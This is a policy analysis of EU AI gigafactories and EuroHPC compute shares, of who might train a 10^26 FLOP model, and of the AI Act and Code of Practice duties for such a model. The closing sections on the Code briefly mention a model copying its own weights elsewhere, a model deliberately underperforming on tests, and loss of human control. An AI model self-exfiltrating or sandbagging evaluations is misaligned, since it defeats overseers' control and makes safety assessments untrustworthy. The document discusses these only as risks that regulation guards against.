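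The rules are less of an obstacle to a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold. At 35% utilisation, such a run needs about 8 million chip-hours, less than 4% of the roughly 210 million JUPITER has in a year. A developer could finish it in 139 days on a tenth of the machine. That would still be a very large award. EuroHPC's fast-lane route for companies stops at 50,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 6 × 10^22 FLOP on chips like JUPITER's, or less than a hundredth of the threshold. In 2024, the four winners of the Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge shared 8 million hours on two older and slower EuroHPC machines. One project on JUPITER would need about as many hours as all four received together, so a model above the threshold is unlikely to emerge there without EuroHPC or the Gauss Centre noticing.

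### The public share of a gigafactory

At a gigafactory, the public owns only the computing time it buys. If the EU reached its 17% limit and the states matched it, the public would pay an amount equal to 34% of the spending on computing equipment. The figures below assume that this would buy 34% of the computing time and that the public would use its share evenly over the year.

| Site | Chips in the public share | 10^25 FLOP at 35% | 10^26 FLOP at 35% |
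|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, phase 1 (25,000) | 8,500 | 39 days | 393 days |
| Lot 2, phase 1 (40,000) | 13,600 | 25 days | 246 days |
| Lot 1, phase 2 (75,000) | 25,500 | 13 days | 131 days |
| Lot 2, phase 2 (100,000) | 34,000 | 10 days | 98 days |

The public share of computing hours will probably be smaller than 34%. Before the call, EuroHPC JU said that the public side would receive a percentage of total computing capacity over five years. Under the tender, the number of hours depends on the consortium's prices. Paying 34% of the equipment cost buys 34% of the hours only if the consortium charges no more per hour than the equipment costs. But the price also has to cover electricity, buildings, staff, interest and perhaps some profit. An hourly price of twice the equipment cost would cut the public share to 17%.

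For a Lot 2 site in phase 1, the EU pays at most €200 million, so the public side has €400 million if the states match that exactly. The states may pay more to secure extra time, within the limits of state aid law. The site's 40,000 H100-equivalents would supply about 1.75 billion hours over five years, and €400 million would buy 34% of those hours only if the price were about €0.67 an hour. At an illustrative €2 an hour, it would buy 11%. EuroHPC expects the steep discounts usual for large, long-term customers, and newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so the true share may fall between 11% and 34%. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million hours, which at €2 an hour would cost €160 million, or 40% of the €400 million.

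Splitting the public time between services further reduces the number of chips available for training. In a first Lot 2 contract, 60% of the public time is for the managed platform, so a 40,000-chip site with a full 34% public share would have about 8,200 chips for public training runs. Those chips would take 41 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than a year to perform 10^26.

The public share is also divided between the EU and the participating states, which each get time in proportion to what they pay under the regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026. The EU alone would have at most 17,000 chips at a full-size Lot 2 site, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 196 days. To train a model of that size faster, EuroHPC would have to persuade the states to pool their hours with the EU's. It would also have to justify giving so much time to one project, because the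 regulation obliges its governing board to correct significant imbalances between types of user when demand isn't being met.

### The clause on undivided allocations

All these public-share figures assume steady use, but EuroHPC JU's clause on exceptionally heavy jobs may let the public combine its hours into a single allocation of chips.

Training a large model benefits from a block of chips reserved for the whole run. Thousands of chips each process part of the data, then must combine their results before the next step can start. If some are reassigned to another customer, the rest must either wait or continue without them, and moving the job takes time.

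The clause could also shorten a training run. Over five years, a 34% share of a full-size Lot 2 site equals about 620 days of the entire machine. If the consortium agreed to provide all 100,000 chips at once, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 33 days instead of 98 and use about 5% of the public's five-year total. The clause does not limit the size of the block, so a public buyer with a modest share could in principle train a model as quickly as a company that rents the entire site.

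A public buyer could get the whole gigafactory for a training run only in principle, because the consortium owes just its best efforts "to the extent possible" and both sides must agree on the timing. The request must come from the contracting authorities, meaning EuroHPC or a participating state, so a start-up with an allocation of hours can't make one itself. By the time of the first request, the consortium will probably have sold most of its capacity to companies that expect their chips to be available. Clearing the machine for a month would mean breaking or renegotiating those contracts, which a best-efforts duty is unlikely to require. It seems a public buyer can count on at most a block about the size of the public share, or somewhat more during a quiet period.

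A run this large can't begin without a formal request from a public authority and a negotiation over dates, so at least one public body will know about it in advance, which helps anyone who wants to test the model. A commercial customer renting the other two-thirds of the site needs no such request.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 33 days cover a single successful run, and developers need much more computing time than that. They try out designs at small scale, train test models to predict how the big one will behave, and sometimes abandon a run that goes wrong. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from its $5.6 million training cost. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If experiments took three times as much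 computing as the final run, a model of 10^26 FLOP would need about 320 million chip-hours in all. That is more than half of the public's five-year total at a 40,000-chip site, even with a full 34% share.

Hardware failures matter less for the calculation because the 35% already allows for them. Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, roughly one every three hours, and still got more than 90% effective training time. A gigafactory that met its minimum with new chips would have about as many chips as Meta used, and in any case fewer than twice as many.

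Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts, changes these estimates more. It follows the main training on text and now accounts for a large part of the total compute for models that reason step by step. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as the main training. Most of the work is generating attempts one token at a time, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so utilisation falls well below 35%. A developer who planned to split 10^26 FLOP equally between the two stages would need longer than the table shows, perhaps considerably longer.

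Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than ordinary training, which needs chips to exchange far more data. In reinforcement learning, chips in different cities can generate attempts separately and send back only the text and its scores, which take up very little space. Ordinary training can also be split between data centres, as Google and OpenAI have done over fast private links, but a consortium new to the technique would probably keep the main training on one site. A Lot 2 project split between two places might then do that training on only the 75,000 chips required at its largest site, which would raise the time for 10^26 FLOP from 33 days to 45.

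If a gigafactory is split between sites in one country, the EU buys computing time only from the largest. If the sites are in several countries, EuroHPC divides the EU's money between them according to their number of chips, or equally if more than one is full size. In EuroHPC's example, a Lot 2 project has 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, so four-fifths of the money would go to the first site and one-fifth to the second. The EU would then hold two smaller blocks of time, which suits many small users better than one developer training a large model.

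### What a model of 10^26 FLOP might do in 2028 or 2029

10^26 FLOP is no longer much by the standards of the leading developers. The biggest companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from chips, running times and costs. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate in its records in mid-2025. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, found that the largest models' training compute had grown at that rate since 2010. If that growth continued from Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2028 would use roughly 10^29 FLOP, about a thousand times the 10^26 FLOP considered here.

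Growth in training compute may well be slower. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because OpenAI got better returns from reinforcement learning than from more pretraining. But even if the largest runs only doubled every year after Grok 4, they would reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. A gigafactory's 10^26 FLOP would be less than a fiftieth of that.

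Better methods make up part of the difference. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months. On that trend, 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 would achieve what about 4 × 10^27 achieved in mid-2025, eight times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The data are consistent with a halving time anywhere from five to fourteen months. Even at fourteen months, 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to 8 × 10^26, still more than the estimate for Grok 4.

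This estimate is a rough guide. It is based on how well models predicted text in standard tests, which is only loosely related to whether they can write an exploit or plan an experiment. It also assumes that the trend continues for five years beyond the end of the data. The trend reflects the best methods in the field, which a European developer may not have because some are trade secrets. On the central estimate, a developer whose methods were two years behind the best in 2028 would get a model roughly on Grok 4's level.

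Models of that generation already worried their developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI took a comparable precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. A model trained on a gigafactory at the end of 2028 could therefore be far behind the frontier and still have abilities that both companies thought they had to guard against in 2025. Its developer would need to be no more than about two years behind the leaders on methods. DeepSeek's results suggest this is possible with a small fraction of the leaders' compute.

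## Who would train a frontier model with public computing time

A full-size gigafactory could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month or two, but most of the start-ups that EuroHPC hopes to attract will never need more than a small part of the machine. A few organisations might want a large block of it. How they get access affects what public bodies know about the model in advance and what conditions they can set.

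### Three ways to get the chips

EuroHPC may hold a competition for open models under its amended regulation, and a developer could get free computing time by winning it. The winner would probably be a consortium of companies and research institutes, because such a consortium won the most recent contest for time on Europe's existing supercomputers.

A European company could instead apply for public access time under the ordinary rules. The regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026 opens this time to users in a member state or in a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. The time is free for public bodies, for companies' research under those programmes, and for the private innovation projects of small firms and scale-ups (young companies that are growing fast). A large company without an EU grant would presumably have to pay. EuroHPC's governing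 board sets the other conditions and may write special rules for projects it considers strategic for the Union.

Dragon LLM, formerly Lingua Custodia, has already used public computing time on existing machines. It had support from the Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024 and access to JUPITER and to Leonardo in Italy, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*. The Commission credits the company's design with matching leading models on a third of the computing power. A company that competes on efficiency has little reason to ask for 50,000 chips.

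Finally, a customer could rent chips at the commercial price from the consortium that owns the site. The customer might be a European laboratory without its own data centre, or one of the American cloud companies that the tender accepts as anchor customers.

A model is publicly trained, as the term is used here, if the EU or the participating states paid for most of its training compute. This includes models trained by competition winners and by companies using public access time. It excludes models trained by commercial customers, even though the advance public purchase helped to finance the facility. A public funder that gives away computing time can attach conditions to it before training starts, whereas a commercial customer has to follow only the general law and the site's own rules.

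Some models will be trained only partly on public chips, because a developer can do the main training on those and the reinforcement learning on its own chips. The AI Act's threshold applies regardless of who paid for the compute.

### The open-model competition in Article 12b(11)

Paragraph 11 of Article 12b lets EuroHPC give European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" free access to the EU's share of computing time at AI Factories and gigafactories. EuroHPC must choose the projects through an open competition across the Union. The projects must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. Member states may add their own computing time, though this doesn't count as a contribution to EuroHPC.

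EuroHPC can hold such a competition but doesn't have to. If it does, it can use several sites for one project, which could make up for the small share of time the EU is likely to have at any single gigafactory. Paragraph 15 also requires the governing board to reserve capacity, with priority in the queue, for EU-funded research projects. A winner with an EU research grant could claim both advantages.

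The paragraph contains no definition of "open" or "frontier", so EuroHPC would have to define both in the competition rules. Some developers who call their models open publish only the weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run, while others also publish the training data and code. An outside tester can examine the finished model in either case, but needs the training data to check, for example, whether it included a test question.

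### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and EUROPA

The Commission and EuroHPC tried out the idea on existing supercomputers by launching the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026, less than a month after the regulation took effect. Applicants had two months to apply. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission promises open models for public authorities, scientists and businesses, in wording close to that of paragraph 11. However, the announcements don't cite that paragraph, and an EU-funded project called AI-BOOST ran the contest.

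*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), published by CINECA, the Italian computing centre that hosts Leonardo, gives the fullest account of the competition's terms. The organisers wanted one model with at least 400 billion parameters, in a modular design such as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The winner had to publish the weights and architecture and comply fully with the AI Act. A private company under European control had to lead each bid. Applicants also had to show that they had already developed models of more than 100 billion parameters, which few European companies besides the French developer Mistral could have done.

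On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium is to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages that performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn, founded in Milan in 2016 as iGenius, makes AI for banks, governments and heavy industry. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that it had already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters. Domyn's partners include two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's applied-research organisation.

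By late October, the plan was to release a model of about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. Domyn had by then released Domyn Edge, a model with 4 billion parameters that it trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens.

EUROPA's prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. Domyn (2026) calls this one of the EU's largest awards of AI computing time, but gives neither a number of hours nor a figure for training compute. A rough estimate is possible. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Going by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the next three machines, Leonardo, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, add about 13,000 together. The grant would then work out as follows:

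37,000 × 2.5% ≈ 930 chips

930 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 8 million chip-hours

At 35% utilisation, that gives about 10^25 FLOP, which is the AI Act's threshold. The figure could be higher if new AI Factory machines count towards the total. It could be about half that if the 2.5% applies only to the time EuroHPC controls. The consortium will also spend some of its hours on experiments.

The computing power EUROPA needs depends on how many of its 500 billion parameters it uses for each token. If it used all of them and trained on 13 trillion tokens, the same number as Domyn Edge, it would need about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the grant. If it used 5.5% of them, like DeepSeek-V3, it would need only about 2 × 10^24. EUROPA will therefore probably finish somewhat below the threshold, but it could cross it if Domyn uses about a quarter of the parameters for each token or adds computing time from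 elsewhere. Domyn says it is building a large supercomputer of its own with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates.

A publicly trained model could come close to the systemic-risk threshold in 2027, a year or more before any gigafactory has to open. Evaluators who are ready only in time for the first gigafactory would be too late for that model.

The organisers' choice of 400 billion parameters as the test of a frontier model is odd. EuroHPC JU (2026) and the Commission both refer to "a computational capacity equivalent to" that number, but parameters measure a model's size, and two models of the same size can differ tenfold in training compute. The size is also not new in Europe, since Mistral released an open model with 675 billion parameters in December 2025.

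### OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and a German competition

The other large public effort is OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres that is building a family of open models for European languages. According to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*, its budget is €37.4 million, which is less than €2 million per partner. In *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, the group promises to publish the data, the training and testing code, and the evaluation results. It also aims to expand safety evaluation in all the official EU languages, which few developers do.

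The models are small so far. As of March 2026, OpenEuroLLM (2026) had trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find out which mix of languages works best. It planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer and a larger one after that. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that EuroHPC had awarded the project more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, but the group said it would need more.

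EuroLLM is a separate project, despite its name. Its 22-billion-parameter model covers the 24 official languages and 11 others. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes it as being as good as or better than international models of its size. CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, is announcing its own collaborators' work, so this claim needs independent confirmation. The team has 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER to add speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

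The last column of the table below assumes that a team puts its whole grant into a single run at 35% utilisation, which no team would do.

| Project | Stated model size | Public computing time | Most it could yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | about 500 billion parameters | up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | about 10^25 FLOP |
| OpenEuroLLM | 8 billion, then a larger model | over 10 million GPU-hours | about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less on older chips |
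| EuroLLM | 22 billion | 2 million GPU-hours | about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

None of these projects has announced a run near 10^26 FLOP, and none has a grant that would allow one.

Germany is taking a different approach through SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which opened a €125 million competition in May 2026 that is meant to produce at least three European frontier laboratories within two years. According to SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026), up to ten teams get as much as €3 million each, up to six of them then get €8 million each, and up to three finalists get €15.5 million each. Incremental improvements to existing designs are ineligible. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026) reports that the agency is betting on a new kind of architecture and tells applicants not to try to catch up with OpenAI.

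A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost €160 million at €2 per chip-hour, the illustrative price used earlier, which is more than the whole €125 million. A finalist that spent all of its €15.5 million on chip-hours could pay for a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP. The Next Web also mentions up to €1 billion in later funding for the three winners. A laboratory with a third of that could afford a final run of 10^26 FLOP, though perhaps not all the experiments before it. The competition ends around the middle of 2028, so its winners may be looking for a great deal of computing power just as the first gigafactories open.

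### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Some people want Europe to put its researchers and money into one institution instead. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", modelled on the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and estimated that its first years would cost tens of billions of euros. A month later, von der Leyen also compared the gigafactories to CERN. But CERN employs scientists and engineers and runs a shared research programme, while a gigafactory rents out machines and its owners may have no plans to build a model.

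The Commission has since used the idea for a smaller project, RAISE, a €107 million pilot launched in November 2025 to help scientists in other fields use AI. That budget is far too small for a frontier laboratory, and RAISE does not aim to be one.

For now, EUROPA is the closest to a joint European effort at the frontier. *Sovereign Compute*, in the newsletter aicentral, criticises the Commission for choosing only one winner, because Europe's whole frontier strategy then depends on a single consortium. This is overstated, since OpenEuroLLM and the SPRIND teams are still at work, but none of them plans a general-purpose model on EUROPA's scale in the near future. If Domyn fails, the next attempt with public computing time will start late. The newsletter also reports that the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Germany's best-known AI developers, in April 2026, which would prevent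 Aleph Alpha from leading a bid under rules that require European control.

### Whether anyone will want a run of 10^26 FLOP

The regulation that provides for the gigafactories is the best reason to expect a very large public training run. In its recitals, the Council justifies building the sites by pointing to frontier models, and predicts that regions able to develop such models will lead in innovation. That justification would look weak without a large training run of some kind. The member states also added paragraph 11 to the regulation, which would have been unnecessary if they expected the sites only to run finished models.

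The size of the Commission's awards supports the same conclusion. In 2024 each of the four Large AI Grand Challenge winners received about 2 million hours on older chips, equal to perhaps 700,000 H100-hours. EUROPA's grant is more than ten times that. Another increase by the same factor would produce a grant of about 90 million H100-hours, more than the 80 million needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Two awards are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the Commission is willing to concentrate computing time on fewer projects.

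Public computing time also attracts interest, though mostly for smaller models. The 2024 competition drew 280 registrations and 94 complete applications, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

The strongest objection is the business model. As Open Future points out, EuroHPC wants the sites to follow a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", in the tender's words, and bidders must provide letters of intent or signed contracts from customers. A consortium with loans to repay will prefer customers who rent a steady number of chips for years. Bidders expect about 70% of demand to come from running finished models. The Berlin think tank interface had already argued in *Built for Purpose?* (2025) for planning the sites around likely demand, and set out scenarios for who might use them.

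The Viennese start-up eustella is an example of what the typical customer may want. It works in the hub of the Austrian AI Factory, among some 85 other AI start-ups, and sells software agents for research and office tasks. It took an open model of 27 billion parameters from the Chinese Qwen family and trained it further on its own data (post-training) instead of training a language model from scratch. *Vier Monate nach dem Launch im AI:AT Coworking Hub* (OTS, 2026) reports that, by eustella's own measurements, the resulting model beat the original in all 14 tests the company ran, by five points on average. Post-training costs a tiny fraction of what building the original model does.

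According to a statement in the same press release, sovereignty in AI means understanding models, developing them further and deciding where they run. By that definition, Europe can be sovereign while using Chinese models on European chips. The weakness of this position is that it depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, demand for a European model would rise quickly, but building one takes a year or more.

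Weak demand is a less convincing argument against a single large run than it seems. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 9% of a full-size Lot 2 site's hours in a year, so such a site could spend nine-tenths of its time on inference and small jobs and still train one model of that size every year. Europe would need evaluators who can handle the model even if only one customer, at one of seven sites, trained one. Weak demand makes such a customer less likely, but it would also leave idle chips that are cheap and easy to get.

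Money and staff are harder to find. EUROPA's prize is computing time, so Domyn and its partners must pay for engineers and data themselves. According to 葉, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says that Europe has the technical resources but needs more investment, and that European companies have to be persuaded to use European systems. Their reluctance makes it harder to raise money, because investors want to see customers. SPRIND believes Europe produces excellent AI researchers but hasn't turned their expertise into leading companies.

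Data is less of an obstacle to a run of this size than people often suppose. At Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of data to parameters, a 10^26 FLOP run would need about 25 trillion tokens. Domyn has already trained a model of only 4 billion parameters on 13 trillion. Most of a larger dataset would have to be English text and code, because far too little text exists in languages such as Maltese or Irish. The shortage would make the model worse in those languages, which a European model is supposed to handle well, but it wouldn't stop the run.

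Private laboratories are a more serious rival. Mistral has the most obvious use for a gigafactory of any European company, but according to the newsletter aicentral it has borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips of its own. Aicentral also claims that no European private company has matched 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity, which can't be right, since by the estimate above that share is fewer than 1,000 H100s. Even if Mistral's chips were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about eight months, or in a little over three if they matched Nvidia's GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic.

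The leading American developers have even less need of a gigafactory for training, because they already operate much larger sites. They would more likely rent European chips to serve European customers. If a commercial customer does train a very large model at a gigafactory, it will probably be a mid-sized company that can raise a few hundred million euros but can't wait two years for its own data centre.

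On present evidence, a publicly trained model near 10^26 FLOP would most likely come from a competition under paragraph 11, which would take a deliberate decision by the EU and several governments. If the consortium charges twice its equipment cost per hour, the EU's own share of a full-size Lot 2 site would be about 8.5%, slightly less than one such run needs in a year. EuroHPC would have to pool time from several sites, spread the run over more than a year or persuade member states to add hours. Each of these takes months to arrange.

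## What the AI Act would require of such a model

Suppose EuroHPC holds a competition for open models, and a consortium of companies and research institutes wins enough computing time for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The consortium plans to train a language model at a gigafactory in 2029 and then publish the weights for anyone to download.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the amendments would change little for this consortium. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from a non-profit that works on AI risk, the main amendments postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. The rules on large models are unchanged, and two documents from July 2025 fill in the detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope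 of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets and will enforce those rules. Its interpretation doesn't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of voluntary commitments drafted by independent experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs for its chapter on safety and security.

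### Counting the compute

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training the consortium's model would take a thousand times that much compute.

The consortium must count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the systemic-risk threshold. If the main run on text takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and another of the consortium's models uses 10^25 FLOP to write training examples, all three count. If the consortium keeps the examples to itself, it must also count the compute used for the ones it discarded, since it had to generate them all to pick the best. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, so the consortium can't reduce the total by training in shorter formats.

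Experiments that only inform the engineers don't count toward the Act's computing threshold. If they use three times as much computing as the final run, the official figure will be about a quarter of the project's total. Model evaluation doesn't count either, so a developer close to the threshold can't stay under it by testing less.

The consortium may estimate the total from its chips and running time or from the number of parameters and tokens, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin makes no difference at 10^26 FLOP, but it would for a model of EUROPA's size. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the threshold.

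Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, may create a loophole because the compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total. The consortium could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it private, and release a distilled version below 10^25. But the European Commission also treats anything the same provider develops from a large training run as one model throughout its life, so the small version might inherit the large one's status. The guidelines don't resolve this conflict, though the Commission could still designate the small model as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities.

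### Notifying the Commission

Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model crosses the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts and to notify if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. The notice must give the figure and explain how the provider calculated it. A consortium awarded the 80 million chip-hours it had applied for could hardly claim not to know that its model would cross the threshold.

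A less careful consortium might make its formal estimate on the day training began and send its notice on day 14. If it used all 100,000 chips of a full-size Lot 2 site, it would have finished more than 40% of the run by then. The news site The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code would have required notice two weeks before training started. The final version has no such rule. Notification is also not a request for permission, so the consortium can continue training without waiting for a reply.

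Whether the Act applies to a model still in training is disputed. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point from the Act. On this reading, a consortium halfway through its training run does not yet have a general-purpose model and has nothing to notify.

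The Commission takes the opposite view, that a model's lifecycle legally begins with the main training run and the duty to assess its risks applies from then on. The wording of Article 52 supports this, since it covers a threshold that "will be met", and so does a recital that expects providers to know before training ends whether their model will meet it. Article 55 also requires providers to address risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. An opponent could answer that a recital can't create a duty, and that "will be met" might refer to a model already on the market that its provider keeps training.

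The Commission's interpretation seems stronger for notification, which would be of little use if it came only after the model was finished. It is weaker for requirements that dictate how a developer runs its experiments. The dispute matters less for a consortium that has promised to publish its weights, because the consortium will need a record of its risk assessment on release day and can't test a half-trained model after training ends.

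### Contesting the classification

The consortium could argue that its model carries no systemic risk despite its size, but it would bear the burden of proof. It must send its arguments with the notification, probably before the model exists, so it would have to rely on forecasts of benchmark results.

The consortium would have a fair case that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it will judge this at the time of notification. By then the largest training runs will probably use at least fifty times as much compute as this model. But the Commission will also look at how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, and this one exceeds it tenfold. It would be awkward, too, for the consortium to tell the Commission that it hadn't built a frontier model after winning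 public money to build one.

The Commission won't exempt a model on the basis of planned safeguards, such as making it refuse dangerous requests. The consortium's duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission grants the exemption, the duties end on the day it tells the consortium, though it can reverse the decision if the facts change.

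This test is relative, which is a problem because a model's ability to help someone make a weapon doesn't shrink when other models overtake it. The danger a model adds depends partly on whether the stronger models are open or restricted by a company's filters, but the legal definition doesn't include that distinction.

### Who the provider is, and what openness excuses

When a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though sometimes the provider may be the consortium itself. Supplying the chips alone would not make EuroHPC the provider, but it could become one if it had the model developed and released it under its own name, since the Act's definition includes public bodies.

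Under the Act, uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act covers models supplied free of charge, but a group of universities giving one away might argue that it isn't engaged in commercial activity. A consortium led by a company that sells AI services would struggle to make that argument.

Providers of open models that aren't classed as systemic-risk don't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office or write documentation for companies that build on the model, and those from outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative inside it. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models, even open ones.

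Losing the open-source exemptions would require a European consortium to write two more sets of documents, which a serious developer would probably write anyway. The licence matters more if the Commission accepts that the model carries no systemic risk, because the exemptions then apply again only if the licence is truly open. A licence that allows only research use, or that requires large companies to ask for separate permission, does not qualify. But the Commission allows a licence to forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

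### The four duties in Article 55

A provider of a systemic-risk model has four further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets out:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm or get around its safeguards.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the Union.
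- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The last duty is awkward at a gigafactory because the consortium answers to the Commission for the security of infrastructure it rents. It would therefore need security terms in its contract with the site's owner.

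Article 55 leaves the testing to the provider. It doesn't require the provider to use an outside evaluator or to get official approval before releasing the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

### What the Code asks for before and during training

The Code sets out a sequence of steps for meeting these four duties. Its safety chapter is relevant only to developers of systemic-risk models, a "small number" of companies according to the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

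A consortium that signs the Code must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out the capability levels at which it would consider a risk unacceptable without stronger protection, and the points during training at which it will run tests. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

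The signatory has up to four weeks after notifying the Commission to complete the Framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. These deadlines suit a project that spends many months on training. If the consortium notified on day 14 of a 33-day run, it could finish its Framework as late as day 42, nine days after the run had ended. If it trained on the public share of the chips, the run would take 98 days and the same deadline would fall before the halfway point. Notifying as soon as it won the computing time would move the deadline earlier, probably to before training began.

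During training, the signatory runs lighter tests, which can be automatic, at points it has chosen. The consortium might test the model when it passed 10^25 FLOP, for example, and again at each quarter of the run. If the results were worrying, it would have to broaden the assessment. A signatory also promises to continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, so a bad result could in principle halt the run. The consortium itself decides whether to halt, while the site charges for the idle chips and other customers may be waiting.

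The signatory must also protect the weights before release, against attackers at least as capable as about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must record every copy of the weights, encrypt them in storage and run background checks on staff who could access them. It must guard against insiders, which under the Code include the model itself, in case it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere.

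None of the security commitments apply if the model is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. That exemption might well cover the consortium in 2029 if Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of strong models.

### Testing before release

Before release, a signatory carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. Its testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, using at least the skill of a malicious user, and allow for the possibility that the model deliberately does badly on tests. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible.

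The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, paid or unpaid, whom the developer does not control. It suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most kinds of test, which is almost as long as the 33-day training run. Any safeguards added afterwards need testing too. A consortium that has booked chips only for its training run would have none left for this testing.

A developer can skip external testing in two cases. The first is when its model is at least about as safe as another model that the developer knows well. That comparison model must have gone through the same assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 would almost certainly outscore the open models of early 2025. The consortium could compare its model with a newer one only if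 it had access to the newer model's weights and enough other information to assess it fully.

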